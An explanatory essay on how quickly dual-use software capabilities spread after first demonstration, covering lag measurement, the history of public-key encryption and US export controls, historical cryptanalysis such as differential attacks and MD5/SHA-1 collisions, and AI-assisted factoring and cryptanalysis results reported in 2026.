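# How fast dual-use software capabilities have spread after their first demonstration

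## What counts as spread, and how a lag is measured

A dual-use capability is one that can be used to protect or to harm. Encryption keeps both bank payments and smugglers' messages private. A program that finds flaws in other software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Such capabilities usually start with few holders, sometimes a single secret office, but anyone can now download many of the best-known ones. How long that spread takes matters to governments and companies because many plans for keeping dangerous software from people who would misuse it only delay its spread.

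In European Union law, "dual-use" items are those with both civil and military uses. They include software and technology, according to *Dual-use export controls*, a summary in the Union's legal database, EUR-Lex. Exporters need authorisation for listed information-security products, as they do for nuclear materials. AI policy usually uses the term more broadly, for things that can serve good or harmful ends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, applies this broader sense to science and technology generally. Its glossary defines a capability in terms of what a person or system can do, how competently, and under which conditions.

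What spreads differs from case to case. In cryptography it is mostly an idea, because a competent programmer can turn a published method into a working program. In hacking it starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Unlike an idea, an exploit stops working on machines where users have installed the maker's repair, though it still works on the rest.

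In AI, the thing that spreads is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays with its developer, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

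### Copies, and what a copy needs

The word "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, credit nuclear control to enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and they find nothing like it in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists other obstacles to the spread of nuclear weapons: complexity, weak institutions and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down.

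Copying a program costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copies. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined user will look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

Still, a person with a copy may lack the skill, computing power or data to do much with it, and these can stay scarce long after the file is freely available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of decisions about releasing AI, therefore separates the date an actor gets an AI model from the date the actor can use it effectively. The gap depends on whether the actor can get the missing resources at the same time or must get them in sequence. A group that has the file but needs three months to get hardware and five to train staff waits five months if it can do both at once, but eight if the staff can only learn on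 the finished hardware.

Computing power also becomes less scarce without any leaks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as converting money into computing operations and operations into performance. Better chips improve the first conversion and better algorithms the second, so the price of any fixed level of performance falls. Training a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More actors can afford the old level each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same improvements also let the richest developers achieve more with their larger budgets, so a follower may reach last year's capability every year without ever catching up.

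A measured lag depends on whether one is timing the spread of a fixed capability ("can do this task") or the distance to whoever is best at the moment. The policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls these fixed-capability and frontier targets, and illustrates the first with a nuclear analogy. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

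### Five milestones, ten lags

Five dates mark the spread of a capability. Private discovery is when someone first achieves it in secret. First demonstration is when someone first shows publicly that it works, whether or not they release the method or tool. Replication is when another actor independently builds something comparable. Stealing the original does not count as replication, though it may affect everyone else in much the same way. Open release is when someone publishes a working tool, code or model that anyone can download. Widespread use begins when people without specialist skill or state resources routinely use the capability.

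A lag is the time between any two of these five dates, so one capability has up to ten lags. A lag may be zero, as when a researcher publishes the code with the first paper. The order of the dates can vary. An open release may make replication pointless, and some capabilities never reach the later milestones.

An invented case shows how far the ten can differ. In January 2010 a security company secretly works out how to unlock a common type of encrypted phone. In July 2012, 30 months later, it shows the trick at a conference and keeps the method to itself. A foreign rival builds its own version six months after the demonstration, in January 2013. Ten months after the demonstration, in May 2013, a hobbyist posts a free tool, and by March 2014, 20 months after it, petty thieves are unlocking stolen phones in bulk. In months, the lags are:

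| From | To first demonstration | To replication | To open release | To widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private discovery | 30 | 36 | 40 | 50 |
| First demonstration | – | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Replication | – | – | 4 | 14 |
| Open release | – | – | – | 10 |

A historian with access to the company's files would say it had the capability to itself for 36 months, while one with only the newspapers would say six. Both counts end at replication, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from where they start. Phone owners would care more about the 20 months between hearing of the danger and encountering it in everyday life. A phone maker that took the danger seriously only when the free tool appeared had ten months before its customers encountered it. "It took more than four years to spread" and "it spread within months" are both fair descriptions of this case, so there is good reason to distrust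 either one if it doesn't state its start and end points.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Here the buffer is 20 months if preparations begin with the conference. Toner would allow it to start earlier, when outsiders can clearly forecast the capability. With good forecasting, the buffer might have included some of the 30 months when the capability was secret.

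### Where the measuring goes wrong

The most obvious difficulty is that some dates are secret. Without the company's files, the table would lose its first row, and the remaining figures would understate how long the first holder was ahead. Secrecy can also make a lag look too long, because public records mostly show the second actor to disclose a capability, who may not be the second to have it. If a foreign intelligence service secretly built the same thing in 2011, the company was not the sole holder for the full 36 months, and the true lag from private discovery to replication is closer to one or two years.

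When a capability has not spread yet, only its minimum lag is known. Statisticians call such cases censored. Suppose three of five capabilities reached open release 4, 6 and 8 months after their first demonstration, and the other two are still closed after 12 and 18 months. The three released cases average six months. If the other two were released tomorrow, the average of all five would be 9.6 months, and it would rise with every further month of delay. The median is safer here because it stays at eight months whenever the other two are released, if ever.

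*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of open-weight AI, measures how long the gaps closed by a newly released open model had lasted. The alternative is to measure forward from today's best closed models, but nobody knows yet when open models will match them. Measuring backward can give odd-looking numbers. When a reader queried a ten-month data point for one model, Kimi K2.5, a reply under the analysis explained that the model itself trailed by less than that but had closed a gap about ten months old. The method allows a fair comparison between this year and earlier years, but it cannot register a gap that no open model has closed, however old the gap is.

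Some cases never make it onto the list, even as censored ones. A hacking tool that its owners keep to themselves for fifteen years and then retire leaves little trace, while a tool that leaks makes the news. Anyone who gathers examples from the public record will therefore find mostly capabilities that spread, and will overestimate how quickly capabilities spread. The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing the outcomes (every flaw in one stockpile, say, or every model above a certain size) and follow all of them. This is rarely possible for secret capabilities.

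The remaining difficulty is disagreement over what counts as comparable, which better records would do little to resolve. Commey dates an actor's access from when that actor can first use an "adequate substitute" for a specified capability. A model may be adequate for finding vulnerabilities but useless for carrying out an intrusion on its own, so its release can end the lag for the first capability but not the second. For AI models, the usual method is to plot the best score so far for leaders and for followers, and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves in months. The result depends on which score is used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* replaced one composite index with another and got a clearly different graph, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported lags in 2026 of four months on its general index but six to seven on hacking. Even on the general index,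 an earlier Epoch AI summary gave an average lag of three months, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave "approximately one year".

The lag also depends on who is trying to catch up. Commey's baseline assumes, for illustration, that well-equipped attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model and ordinary defenders need 1.43. These values are not measurements, but they show that a single figure for the lag to replication averages over very different actors. The averages also hide how much depends on luck. Commey's model gives each group a constant chance of success over time, so on these values the defenders would still find a substitute first in about 42 percent of cases.

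### Calendar lag and catch-up time

Epoch AI reports calendar lags, meaning the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. A calendar lag can differ greatly from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of what an agreement to pause AI development would need, the economist Li Gan (2026) explains that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader already knows. In AI, one way to learn from the leader is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader.

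In a simple example using Gan's equation, the leader is six steps ahead and both sides move one step a month, so the calendar lag is six months. Of the follower's monthly step, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 is borrowed from the leader. If the leader stops, the borrowed part shrinks as the gap closes. With three steps left, it has halved to 0.4 and the follower moves 0.6 steps a month; near the end, the follower moves at little more than its own 0.2. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month (here 0.8/6, or about 0.13) and *u* is the ratio of borrowed to own progress when the leader stops (here 4). This gives about 12 months, twice the calendar lag. A follower that moved one step a month entirely through its own research would catch up in six.

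Gan's main scenario also pairs a six-month lag with a 12-month catch-up. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to them, so the scenario is not evidence that the 12-month figure is right. For both figures to hold in the model, the follower must draw about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly.

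Catch-up time can also be shorter than the measured lag. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so in the same scenario a follower that kept to the pause for two years and then broke it would need only 5.74 months to reach the halted leader. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start. A measured lag of six months can therefore mean a safe lead of a year or of a few months, depending on how much the follower borrows and what hardware it has.

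A nonproliferation strategy aims to lower risk by limiting a capability to a few actors. It assumes that controls can lengthen the lag between private discovery and the first use by a dangerous outsider, either indefinitely (which Toner thinks is unworkable for AI) or until defences are ready. It also assumes that these controls delay attackers longer than they delay defenders.

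## Public-key encryption and the attempt to control it, 1970 to 2000

Historians rarely know when a secret capability began, but they know approximately when public-key encryption did. British intelligence invented it in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics invented it again a few years later, and the US government then spent more than two decades trying to slow its spread.

Before public-key encryption, two people had to share a key before they could write to each other in secret. An army could send one by courier, but ordinary people can't do that for everyone they deal with. For a thousand people to write privately to one another, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. With public-key encryption, each person needs just two, a public key that anybody can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it. Paul van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on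 Society* quotes Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors, comparing this to a letter box, where anybody can put a message in but only one person can get it out.

The best-known method is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. Suppose Ann picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and a second number, 7, but keeps the primes secret. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the seventh power (16,384), divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Ann's private key is a number that, when multiplied by 7 and divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, leaves a remainder of 1. She can use 3, because 7 × 3 = 21. She raises 16 to the third power (4,096), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which is Bob's message. An eavesdropper knows 33, 7 and 16, but to work out the private key needs the 20, and must split 33 into its primes to get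 it. This is easy for 33, but far beyond ordinary computers when the primes have a few hundred digits each.

A related method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, lets two strangers agree on a secret number while others listen. Ann and Bob openly choose a prime, say 11, and a base, say 2. Ann secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder when 2³ is divided by 11, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder for 2⁴, which is 5. Ann raises Bob's 5 to the power 3, Bob raises Ann's 8 to the power 4, and both get a remainder of 4 after dividing by 11. They can then use that number as the key to an ordinary cipher.

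### Invented twice

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage vast quantities of keys, and that everyone assumed secure communication needed a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone system in which the listener adds noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtracts it at the receiving end. An interceptor hears nothing useful, even though the two parties share no key, because the recipient helps hide the message. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encipherment allowed something similar, and within minutes he had proved that it did. His proof, set out in a January 1970 report, relied on look-up tables too large for anyone to build.

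Nearly four years later, a colleague, Clifford Cocks (1973), found a practical version. His scheme, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, multiplies two primes as RSA does. The main difference is that the sender uses the product itself as the power, so Bob would have raised his 4 to the 33rd power instead of the seventh. Two months later, Malcolm Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, proposed a scheme in which a message is sent three times. The sender locks it, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. Williamson later found the simpler exchange now named after Diffie and Hellman, but did not write it up until August 1976.

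In the United States, the same problem arose publicly. In 1973 the government began asking for a standard cipher to protect computer data, and using it widely would require a way to distribute keys. Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a solution for a course project in the autumn of 1974, but got a cool reception and dropped the course. Diffie, who was working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, thought of public keys in May 1975, and Hellman found the key exchange a year later. They gave talks on their ideas in June 1976 and published "New Directions in Cryptography" that November. RSA followed in April 1977.

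| Idea | GCHQ, in secret | Public researchers | Lag from private discovery to replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 (Ellis) | May 1975 (Diffie) | 5 years 4 months |
| A practical method using two primes | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 (Williamson) | May 1976 (Hellman) | At most 2 years 4 months |

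Dated documents alone put Hellman's key exchange three months before Williamson's. The other two lags are minimums, because someone else may have made those discoveries before GCHQ. Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that outsiders don't know whether the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had the idea before hearing of it from the British.

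GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, 27 years after Ellis's report, and no leak helped the Americans. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material but still regarded their technique as classified. The academics came to the problem on their own, from the standard cipher and from early speculation about buying and selling through home terminals, so tighter security at GCHQ would not have lengthened the lag.

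It is also unclear how much GCHQ gained from its lead. Schneier argues that the British never saw their invention as a solution to the key-distribution problem and never thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Ellis's history opens with the armed forces' trouble with keys, but he wrote it long afterwards, and van Oorschot reports Diffie's observation that the 1970 report does not mention this as a motive. In December 1977, after RSA had appeared in *Scientific American*, Ellis wrote in an internal paper that people were now considering the technique for possible applications.

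### From the journal to the browser

After the August 1977 column in *Scientific American*, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report on RSA. The first free tool to reach a wide public, Philip Zimmermann's email program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), did not appear until 1991, about 15 years after the first demonstration in June 1976. Widespread use began in March 1995, when Netscape built encryption into its web browser and people with no knowledge of the mathematics started using RSA to send their credit card details. The lag from first demonstration to widespread use was almost 19 years, compared with three to five years for rediscovery.

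A few people with the right question were enough to rediscover public-key encryption, but slow computers and patents delayed its mass use. The arithmetic was slow on the machines of the day, and even the NSA did not deploy its public-key telephones until the second half of the 1980s. Stanford and MIT had patented the main methods, and the publisher O'Reilly calls those patents a major barrier to most people and companies for two decades. The patent on Diffie-Hellman key exchange lasted until April 1997.

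Users also had to know whose public key they had, since an impostor can publish one under someone else's name. An MIT undergraduate, Loren Kohnfelder, proposed signed certificates for this in 1978, but these required an issuer that users trusted. Browser makers solved this by building a list of trusted issuers into their software. Email has no equivalent that works for everyone, and in 2020 van Oorschot still did not expect a universal system of secure email. WhatsApp, which controls its whole network, switched on encryption for more than a billion users in April 2016 without asking them to do anything.

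Above all, few people wanted encryption. Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, recalled that the only early buyers besides governments were drug dealers. He had feared that foreign countries would adopt the academics' methods and the agency would lose access to their communications, but they adopted them much more slowly than expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." The web created demand by giving millions of people a reason to send private information to strangers.

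### Warning letters and voluntary review

The NSA's trouble with the academics began in July 1977, when J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers. Meyer warned that publishing on encryption could break arms export laws. Reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative, according to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

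Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but warned that he could still go to jail. The lawyer also thought a professor could survive a court case better than a student, so Hellman presented the papers of two graduate students at a symposium at Cornell that October. One of the students, Merkle, stood beside him on the stage in silence. The government took no action.

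The US government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications. It ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and it gave three engineers in Seattle a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Officials lifted both orders in 1978 after protests.

Inman then sought a law restricting cryptographic research, modeled on the one covering atomic secrets. An internal NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival". A study group that included the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and instead recommended a voluntary system, in which authors would send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal but could ignore its advice. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Its officials still worried that a "blockbuster"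 paper might slip through.

The NSA had already reviewed and approved the application for the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because the proposal was so general that reviewers did not see what might come of it. Reviewers can only stop a discovery that somebody can recognise in advance, and voluntary review began three years after RSA in any case. Accounts differ on whether the scheme ended, but on either account it kept very little out of print. Inman remembered that it "fell apart" after about a decade, while the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research.

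### Limits on exports

Export rules gave the government more control. Diffie, by then an engineer at Sun Microsystems, and Susan Landau explain how in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). American law classed all encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Approval took weeks or months, and a firm that sold through resellers often did not know who the customer was. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a strong version for home and a weak one for export, but that was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Most companies sold the weak version to everyone, so the export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where Congress had never restricted it.

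In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the company RSA Data Security on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. An attacker can always try every key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. The same machine would have needed about 5,500 years for the 56-bit keys of the US government's standard cipher. The deal still had a drawback for the NSA, whose equipment had a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording. Diffie and Landau argue that weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have seriously hampered that selection.

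PGP used far longer keys than the rules allowed, and it was free. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then the case was dropped without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect this was partly because MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a file. The government did not challenge the book, so a prosecution over the electronic version of the same text would have looked odd.

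In 1993 the government also offered an alternative, the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key and gave investigators access through spare keys held by federal agencies. Almost all the written comments it received on the proposal were hostile. It adopted the chip as a standard anyway in 1994, but hardly anyone bought one.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly and have many other uses. To show that this distinction made little sense, he wrote Snuffle, a program of under four pages that turns a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish the code, the instructions or the academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

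In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, so requiring a licence to publish it restrains speech. The licensing rules had no firm time limit, no clear criteria and no review by a judge. The dissenting judge replied that most people who download encryption code want to encrypt things, not to read it, and that exporting it is closer to shipping a machine than to giving a lecture. The dissent is surely right about what most users want. The majority answered that a text does not lose its protection because it also does something, and it limited its holding to source code in scientific use.

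The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Bernstein could publish, but the case left no binding precedent on whether the US government may require licenses for encryption code.

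The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the government offered easier export of 56-bit products to companies that promised to build in key recovery, a successor to Clipper's spare keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, when customers were already asking for 128 bits. On 14 January 2000 new rules allowed the export of most retail products of any key length after a single review, and let programmers post open-source code if they notified the government. Sales to foreign governments remained subject to export controls.

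Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat from export controls to several pressures. The internet had created demand for encryption, foreign competitors were ready to meet it, and a bill to loosen the rules was on its way to the House floor. Open-source software was the hardest pressure for the old system to handle. Export law was written for finished products with an identifiable maker, but volunteers abroad could add strong encryption to any program whose source code they had.

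### What the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau conclude that export controls prevented the widespread deployment of cryptography for forty of the fifty years in which the United States used them. This probably overstates the controls' effect. Diffie and Landau also write that cryptography was almost entirely military after the Second World War, so for much of that time there was no civilian spread to prevent. Inman recalled that there was supply but no demand, which suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle in the 1980s either, although customers may not have asked for encryption because nobody was selling it. The controls had their clearest effect after the web created a mass market. Encryption reached browsers in March 1995 and the key-length limits ended in January 2000, so the controls can have delayed strong encryption in browsers by at most four years and ten months.

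If the aim was to keep strong encryption from dangerous people, the delay affected the wrong people. Anyone determined to hide something could have used PGP from 1991, while customers who used whatever came with the computer got 40-bit keys. But the NSA also wanted to read the ordinary traffic of foreign governments and companies, most of which took no special trouble over security, and a few more years of weak defaults were useful for that.

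The weak defaults also remained in use after the rules ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a cipher. To satisfy the export limits, designers in the 1990s included "export" modes with public keys of no more than 512 bits, and many operators left them on after 2000. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Attack of the week* (2015) that these modes still survived. Most experts thought this harmless, since modern browsers no longer asked for them.

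In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could alter their opening exchange so that the website offered an export key, which many browsers accepted because of bugs. The attacker then had to factor a 512-bit number, which takes about four days on a single large server. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys on the day of the announcement.

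Logjam, which followed within months, did the same to Diffie-Hellman exchange through a flaw in the design of the protocol itself. The flaw affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites. A prime, like Ann and Bob's 11, is public, so many websites can share one, and most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that two 512-bit primes served 92 percent of the vulnerable sites. After a week of computing on each prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

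Browser makers fixed both flaws 15 years after the export limits ended. One of the websites vulnerable to FREAK belonged to the NSA, according to AFP's *Newly found online security flaw stems from 1990s* (2015).

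## Methods for breaking encryption, from differential cryptanalysis to the AI findings of 2026

Some methods for breaking codes stayed secret for much longer than public-key encryption did. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking many kinds of cipher, by about 1974. The public first heard of it in 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented it at a conference.

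Differential cryptanalysis works on pairs of messages. Suppose a cipher begins by adding a secret number to each message. An attacker cannot tell what 5 and 8 will become, but knows that the results will still be 3 apart. To hide such patterns, the cipher then replaces each piece of the message with another from a fixed table. If the table is uneven, some differences come out more often than others. An attacker who collects enough encrypted pairs can use these patterns to rule out keys until only one is left.

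IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit standard cipher, with advice from the NSA. Neither would explain how the designers had chosen the cipher's tables, and Diffie and Hellman were among those who suspected a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir found that the tables resisted differential cryptanalysis unusually well, though the method easily broke several other ciphers. Small changes to the tables made DES much weaker. Their best attack on the full cipher, from 1992, needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

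Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, confirmed in IBM's research journal in 1994 that this was deliberate. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had written rules to make the tables resist it. Each table accepts 64 inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given difference. One rule allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference, compared with two in a perfectly even table. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

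The lag from private discovery to first demonstration was therefore at least 16 years, and possibly longer, since outsiders don't know when the NSA first had the idea. The journalist Steven Levy reports that IBM's researchers found the method themselves and that the NSA already knew it. If so, the first replication was also secret.

Few people outside government were looking for such attacks, because academics had hardly any serious ciphers to study before DES. The secrecy also hurt defenders. DES protected its users from an attack they had never heard of, but in 1987, 13 years after American designers began guarding against that attack, the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher, FEAL, that turned out to be very weak against it.

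### Collisions in MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. If a very poor hash function added up a number's digits and kept the last digit of the sum, 45 and 72 would collide, because both give 9. Every hash function has collisions, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody can find one in a good hash function. Digital signatures depend on this, because the signer signs only the fingerprint. Someone who persuades a company to sign a harmless document can attach the same signature to any other document that collides with it.

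Ron Rivest, another of RSA's inventors, published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints have 128 bits, so finding a collision by luck would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts. The German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its central component in 1996. In August 2004, Wang Xiaoyun and three colleagues announced collisions in the complete function. Their colliding files were meaningless strings, which made the danger easy to dismiss.

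In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed that an attacker could take any two files and make them collide, meaning produce the same hash, by adding data to each. In December 2008 they and four others used an improved version to forge a certificate that made them a certificate authority, one of the issuers that browsers trust, which would have let them impersonate any secure site. The computing took a day or two on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. They gave the certificate an expiry date in 2004 so that it would be useless if stolen. The forgery came four years and four months after the first collision, which was found in August 2004.

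The next known forgery was used in Flame, a spying program whose discovery security researchers announced in May 2012. Flame had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, and it spread inside networks by posing as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft signature. Stevens examined the forged certificate, which was dated February 2010, and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the MD5 attack. They may have built on the 2007 paper or developed the attack earlier on their own. In either case, they had a working forgery within 14 months of the public one. A Microsoft licensing service was still signing certificates with MD5 more than five years after the first collision.

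Users of SHA-1, which the NSA designed and the US government adopted in 1995, had more warning. Finding a collision in its 160-bit fingerprints should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues described an attack that needed 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer but still a huge number. Twelve years later, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced an actual collision. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin announced the more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how both files begin.

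| Date | Collision in SHA-1 | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Forecast for 2015 | $700,000 |
| October 2012 | Forecast for 2018 | $173,000 |
| February 2017 | First collision | $110,000 to $560,000 for the main stage, at rental prices |
| January 2020 | First collision with chosen beginnings | About $75,000 spent; $45,000 estimated for a repeat |
| January 2020 | Ordinary collision | $11,000 (estimate) |

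Jesse Walker of Intel made the 2012 forecasts, and Schneier published them with the comment that organised criminals would be able to afford a collision by 2018. Browser makers used the time to phase out SHA-1, but Google's Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only in January 2017, a month before the collision. A government could have bought one earlier, since Walker put the 2012 price at under $3 million. The 12 years are therefore the lag from the published theory to the first public collision, and a secret one may have come sooner.

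### Factoring records

Researchers measure progress towards breaking RSA by factoring challenge numbers that the company behind it published. The public record rose from 768 bits in December 2009 to 829 in February 2020, then did not change for six and a half years.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Lu worked with Cognition's AI agent, Devin, and Weis with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips also used to train AI models, and ran it on machines that would otherwise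 have been idle.

Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says the second record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running at once. The run ended on 19 September, so it must have started within a week of Lu's announcement, and Weis may well have been preparing before the announcement.

These records involved no new mathematics. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous website that tracks the question, lists a third number factored in 2026, of 895 bits, and attributes all three results to faster engineering. It estimates that the 2,048-bit keys now in standard use are about 35 billion times harder to break than the 896-bit record. The 1,024-bit keys that some old systems still use are in more danger. Ivezic reports that Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break them.

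Anyone could have downloaded factoring software years earlier, but few people had both the chips and the skill to make it run well on them. The agents supplied much of that skill. Commey distinguishes between getting a tool and being able to use it, and here AI shortened the time needed for the second.

### What Anthropic published

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two code-breaking results by Claude Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. Matthew Green explained them the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), describing the two as very different in quality.

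One result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory factor RSA's numbers quickly but which nobody has yet built on the necessary scale. The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, so a version meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps would withstand about 2⁶⁴. A program based on the attack took a few hours to break a weakened version that HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge. Nobody was using HAWK yet, but it was well into evaluation for a future standard. Doubling the key size would restore its strength but remove the efficiency that was its main advantage.

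The other result improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

Green was most worried that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had extended well-known tools that any specialist could have picked up. Other people with a capable model could presumably assemble similar attacks from the same published tools, so a developer that kept one secret could not count on others taking as long to find it as they did with differential cryptanalysis.

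By October, Green was predicting that AI might vastly outperform people at breaking all kinds of ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic, because cryptographers tend to make ciphers stronger than they need to be.

### Weaknesses the labs have not described

In late November, outsiders were speculating that AI labs had cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026) mentioned the rumour in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* on 28 November and gave a reason to doubt it.

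Two days later, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers noted the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

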